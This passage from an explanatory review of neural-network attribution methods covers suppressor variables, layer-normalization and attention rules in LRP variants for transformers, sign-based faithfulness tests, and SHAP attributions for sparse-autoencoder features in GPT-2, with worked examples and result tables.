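The researchers also generated explanations for images of clothing using networks trained on other data. Gradient maps from a network trained only on handwritten digits had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from the network trained on clothing, but a rank correlation of almost exactly zero. A person comparing the two maps by eye would see the same shirt in both and could miss that the pixel rankings are unrelated.

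In an accompanying study, people saw a dog-breed classifier's predictions along with maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. They rejected classifiers with wrong labels or random top layers, but mostly because the predictions were wrong. For the classifier that relied on backgrounds, most noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected areas, but their median ratings were still 2, 2 and 3, and some people recommended it.

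### Inputs that only cancel noise

In all these designs, an input that matters to the network is also evidence about the answer. The two can come apart even in a linear model. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, generate two inputs from a signal y and a noise term ε:

(x₁, x₂) = y · (1, 0) + ε · (1, 1)

Suppose x₁ = y + ε and x₂ = ε, where y is the target and ε is noise. A model with weights (1, −1) recovers y exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = y. The input x₂ contains no information about y, and helps only because subtracting it removes the noise. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that parts of a photograph's background that show the lighting could play this role.

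For y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, and the methods give:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, deconvolution, guided backpropagation | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, LRP-epsilon | 2.5 | −2 |
| Integrated Gradients and Shapley value, baseline of zeros | 2.5 | −2 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.5 | 0 |

PatternAttribution estimates from data how each input varies with the output, cov(x, y) / var(y), which is (1, 0) here. It multiplies this by the weights and the output, so x₂ receives zero attribution.

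A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative input. If the noise direction is (1, 0.4), the weights must be (1, −2.5) to cancel it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) describes such cases and shows analytically that several attribution methods cannot give a suppressor zero attribution when the inputs are correlated. Anyone who takes the larger attribution as the stronger sign of a disease, for example, would choose the suppressor over the informative input.

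The network does use x₂, since replacing it with 0 in the example changes the output from 0.5 to 2.5. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) accepts that a model benefits from such an input, because x₂ becomes informative once x₁ is known. If x₁ is 2.5, learning that x₂ is 2 fixes y at 0.5. If faithfulness means agreement with what the network computed, then attributing zero to x₂ would be a mistake, and the example gives no reason to call the gradient unfaithful. Kindermans and colleagues themselves treat the gradient as a correct description of the function, and object only to treating it as a description of the signal.

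*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues for a different standard, that only features statistically associated with the target should receive importance. Changing a suppressor has no effect on the target in the real world, and a method that cannot tell suppressors from associated features cannot help to find confounders. These are good practical reasons if the purpose is to learn about the world from a model, but the standard does not work as a test of faithfulness. Suppose the target is 1 when exactly one of two coins shows heads. Neither coin alone is associated with the target, so both would have to receive zero importance, even though the output depends only on them. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the same objection to judging features one at a time.

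Much of the disagreement is about whether to attribute the output to the network's inputs or to the sources behind them. The noise ε adds 2 to the output through x₁ and subtracts 2 through x₂, so its net contribution is zero and the output comes entirely from the source y. The input x₂, however, contributes −2. A saliency map attributes the output to inputs, so it can support the claim that a network used a region of a brain scan, but not that the region contains signs of disease.

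How often this matters in deep networks is uncertain. Kindermans and colleagues measured how well different directions captured the information in each neuron's input in VGG-16. In the higher layers, the neurons' own weights did little better than random directions, which suggests that many weights serve to cancel part of the input. But when they removed image patches in the order given by each method's map, the linear version of their method, which solves the two-input example, beat only random order. A version that treats active and inactive ReLUs separately did best. This version is the PatternAttribution whose maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the upper layers.

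Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) propose a newer remedy in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. They start with a linear model that follows the network locally, such as one from LIME, and use the data around the input to convert its coefficients into an estimate of the signal. This reduced attribution to suppressors on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark of synthetic images with known informative pixels. The corrected map estimates where the signal is, but the original coefficients remain the better guide to what the network did with its inputs.

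## Tests on transformers and language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks with ReLUs. Nearly all language models and many newer image classifiers are transformers, which also multiply and divide internal values by one another. These operations cause new problems for attribution methods.

### Attention, softmax and layer normalization

A transformer cuts its input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image) and represents each one as a vector. Attention layers then pass information between tokens. From every token, such a layer computes a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of token j with the key of each token i to get a score q_ij, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and outputs a weighted average of the values:

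p_ij = exp(q_ij) / Σ_k exp(q_kj)

y_j = Σ_i p_ij · v_i

A token therefore affects the output in two ways, through its value and through the weights.

Layer normalization rescales a token's vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1:

y_i = (x_i − mean) / √(variance + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Transformers also contain ordinary linear layers, often followed by GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

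Several earlier results depend on ReLUs. Ancona and colleagues' proof that LRP-epsilon equals gradient times input requires an activation function whose output divided by its input equals its slope. GELU does not meet this condition, since at an input of 1 the ratio is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation are rules for ReLUs and have no obvious counterpart for GELU. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, the Shapley value and LIME depend only on the function the network computes, so they apply unchanged. The rank-1 result for the z-plus rule requires non-negative matrices but does not require ReLUs. It may also apply to Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, because these weights are never negative.

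### Why the sum disappears at layer normalization

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, proved that gradient times input loses almost its whole total at a layer normalization:

sum before the layer = (1 − variance / (variance + ε)) · sum after the layer

With a variance of 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the total remains. This is because the sum of gradient times input measures how the output changes when all entries grow by the same percentage. Layer normalization undoes such growth, so the output barely changes.

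Their remedy is to treat the standard deviation as a constant. The layer then only subtracts the mean and multiplies by a fixed number, so the proportional LRP rule applies:

R(x_i) = Σ_j [x_i · (δ_ij − 1/N) / (x_j − mean)] · R(y_j)

Here N is the number of entries, and δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise.

The vector (1, 1, 3, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so with a negligible ε the normalized vector y is (−1, −1, 1, 1). If the network's output is 3y₃ + y₄, its value is 4.

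| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Standard deviation held constant | −1 | −1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Fall in output if the entry becomes 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 5.84 | 0.33 | 6.47 |

The new rule restores the sum and comes close to the deletion effects for x₃ and x₄. But it gives x₁ and x₂ the wrong sign, counting them as evidence against the output. Deleting either one lowers the output slightly, because the remaining entries are more spread out and the layer divides by a larger number. The rule ignores this change in the divisor by design.

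### Two ways to treat the attention weights

At attention layers, the total relevance from gradient times input can instead be too large. Ali and colleagues show that the excess depends on the covariance between the scores and the values. They again fix the problem by holding part of the layer constant, here the attention weights, and pass relevance back only through the values. Later papers call this method CP-LRP.

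Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted relevance to reach the queries and keys as well. Besides splitting products equally, AttnLRP uses this rule for the softmax:

R(q_i) = q_i · (R(p_i) − p_i · Σ_k R(p_k))

As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out, this is simply gradient times input for that one layer.

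Suppose a query attends to two tokens with values 0 and 4. Each token's score is the product of the query, the token's value and a constant, which gives scores of 0 and 1.10. The weights are then ¼ and ¾, and the output is 3.

| Method | Token with value 4 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 3.82 | 0.82 | 4.65 |
| CP-LRP | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.71 | 0.21 | 1.91 |
| Fall in output if set to 0 | 3 | 1 | – |

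CP-LRP preserves the total relevance of 3 but assigns none to the query, even though setting the query to 0 would make the weights equal and lower the output to 2. AttnLRP assigns the query some relevance but distributes only 1.91 of the 3. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the rest to a constant inside the softmax, which produces equal weights even when all scores are zero. AttnLRP therefore preserves the total only if this constant's share is included.

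Restoring the sum does not always improve the ranking of the inputs. Ali and colleagues ran an insertion-style test on film reviews, where gradient times input scored 0.847 and random order scored 0.664. The attention repair alone raised the score to 0.855, the normalization repair alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. On a transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sums of gradient times input were almost anticorrelated with the outputs. The method still scored 0.942 there, compared with 0.948 after both repairs.

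### Which methods still trail

Achtibat and colleagues compared many methods on a vision transformer and on LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They removed tokens in order of relevance, once from most to least relevant and once in reverse, and measured the area between the two resulting curves, where a larger area is better.

| Method | Images | Film reviews | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|
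| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Grad-CAM, adapted | 0.27 | −0.82 | 2.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| CP-LRP, gamma rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Gradient times input clearly trails, and on LLaMA 2 it is hardly better than random. Grad-CAM, in a version that weights the last attention map by its gradient, also does poorly here. But Grad-CAM did well on the breast MRI transformer of Poolpol and colleagues. It also did well on a test of plausibility, where the task was to mark the answer to a question in a text. On the language model Mixtral, its top-ranked token was part of the answer 82% of the time, compared with 68% for Integrated Gradients.

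The table does not include the plain gradient or LIME. SmoothGrad, the method in the table most similar to the plain gradient, beat random order only on film reviews. KernelSHAP, which is LIME with weights that yield Shapley values, did better than every gradient-based method on images, so these results give no reason to think LIME would come last.

On images, most of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP comes from the rule used in the linear layers. Switching CP-LRP from the epsilon to the gamma rule in those layers raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, while AttnLRP's different treatment of attention added only 0.13. On LLaMA 2, where both methods used the epsilon rule, the treatment of attention mattered much more.

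On BERT, You and colleagues found the opposite order when they compared attributions with the effect of masking one token at a time. For short film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. They blame AttnLRP's softmax rule, since bypassing it in the middle and later layers helped most. For longer reviews, the two LRP methods were nearly equal, at 0.26 and 0.25.

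Masking tokens one at a time gives an incomplete measure of their importance, however. When You and colleagues ranked tokens by the effect of masking each one, the ranking scored 3.14 in a removal test on the longer reviews, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for CP-LRP. One likely reason is redundancy. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", masking either word may change little, although masking both would change the model's prediction.

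### Whether the sign is right

Removal tests mostly check how a method ranks the inputs. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) checks the sign of the attribution instead. Its polarity test removes the token with the largest attribution in absolute value. The model's confidence in its prediction should fall if that attribution is positive and rise if it is negative. Any other change counts as a violation. The paper averages the results over three ways of removing a token: cutting it out, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a mask.

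| Method | Convolutional and recurrent models with attention | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Gradient times input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention times gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| LRP on the last layer's attention heads | – | 46.1% |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | – | 21.2% |

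On transformers, gradient times input had the wrong sign about half the time, no better than chance. Raw attention weights are never negative, so they have the wrong sign whenever the top token counts against the prediction.

Liu and colleagues suggest that depth is the cause. When they added non-linear layers to the convolutional and recurrent models, violations became more common for almost every method. But they did not vary the depth of a transformer, and the two columns also differ in their tasks, because both transformers answered questions about images.

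Layer normalization could also explain the polarity test's result for gradient times input, although the test did not include a check for this. A token's score is usually the sum of gradient times input over the entries of its vector, and in the example above this sum was exactly 0 although the output was 4. Models based on BERT normalize token vectors before the first attention layer, so scores computed from the vectors before that step are close to zero and their signs mean little.

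Failing the polarity test does not always prove that an attribution is wrong. In Lundberg and Lee's sickness example, each of the two symptoms has a Shapley value of 1, but removing either one raises the score from 2 to 5. The Shapley value would fail the test here because it also averages in cases where the other symptom is absent. This defense is weaker for gradient times input, which is supposed to describe small changes around the actual input.

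### Position information

Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so transformers add information about position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that LRP methods lose the relevance that belongs to this information. In some models, the input vector is the sum of a word vector and a position vector. If the word contributes 1 and the position contributes 3 to an entry with a relevance of 8, the proportional rule assigns 2 to the word and 6 to the position. A method that reports only the word's share loses the 6. Ali and colleagues avoided this by treating the sum of the two vectors as the input.

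Other models, including LLaMA, rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. For these, Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance of the rotated query and key to the rotation in every layer, then add that half to the token's score. They prove that their rules preserve total relevance, but the final scores keep only positive amounts, so they no longer sum to that total and cannot show evidence against a prediction.

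The new rules brought modest gains over AttnLRP on LLaMA 2. In an insertion-style test on film reviews, the score rose from 0.779 to 0.796. On a much smaller LLaMA model, one error measure fell by 39% and another worsened slightly. The 51% reduction reported in the paper is for a version that uses position alone.

On three sizes of the vision transformer DeiT, the new rules preserved accuracy better when patches were removed in order from least to most relevant. For the predicted class, the area under the accuracy curve rose by 2.8 to 6.3 points. When the most relevant patches were removed first, the new rules did worse than AttnLRP in three of six comparisons. Their maps cover more of the object, which may explain both results. A broad map keeps the whole object in the image until late in the first test, but it does not necessarily rank the most important patch first.

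Scores from position alone did about as well as AttnLRP on LLaMA, and Bakish and colleagues conclude that position carries much of the signal. But the relevance given to a positional rotation comes from the token's query and key, which also depend on the token's content, so the "position" score partly reflects content.

A newer kind of method for vision transformers trains a second network to produce the maps. In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train this network directly on deletion and insertion scores and report better results than existing methods. A good deletion score is then no longer independent evidence of faithfulness, because training could also reward maps that exploit the classifier's reaction to the odd-looking holes that deletion leaves in an image. The researchers try to limit such shortcuts by removing whole regions of varying size during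 training.

### Features inside a language model

Attribution methods can also score a model's internal features instead of its input tokens. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an internal vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the features in the dictionary respond to a recognizable topic. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested attributions for such features in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters.

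They first trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from the features whether a film review is positive. One was linear and the other had a hidden layer with ReLUs. They attributed the probes' outputs to the features using Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and gradient times the distance from a baseline. Then they strengthened each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" minus the logit for "awful". The table gives the rank correlation between these changes and the attributions, averaged over 2,000 sentences.

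| Probe and attribution | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear, probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Hidden layer, Shapley value | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Hidden layer, Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Hidden layer, gradient times distance | 0.20 | −0.03 |

None of the attribution methods predicted the direction of the effects. For the probe with a hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated much more strongly with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed warn against treating agreement between methods as evidence of faithfulness.

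The results are weaker evidence against the methods themselves. For a linear probe, all three methods give exactly correct contributions to the probe's output. Any mismatch with GPT-2 must therefore have another cause, such as the probe and GPT-2 using different information.

Averaging probably explains much of the failure on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to arbitrary. The weight alone, which this noise doesn't affect, correlated with direction at 0.41. Attributions for individual sentences also did better than the averages. In a test that switched off active features one at a time, they correlated with direction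 at 0.14 for the linear probe, compared with −0.31 for the averages.

In a final experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, Shapley values identified the features whose activation had changed with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Another possible reason is that the deleted word's own features are no longer active in the edited sentence, so there is little for an attribution to identify.
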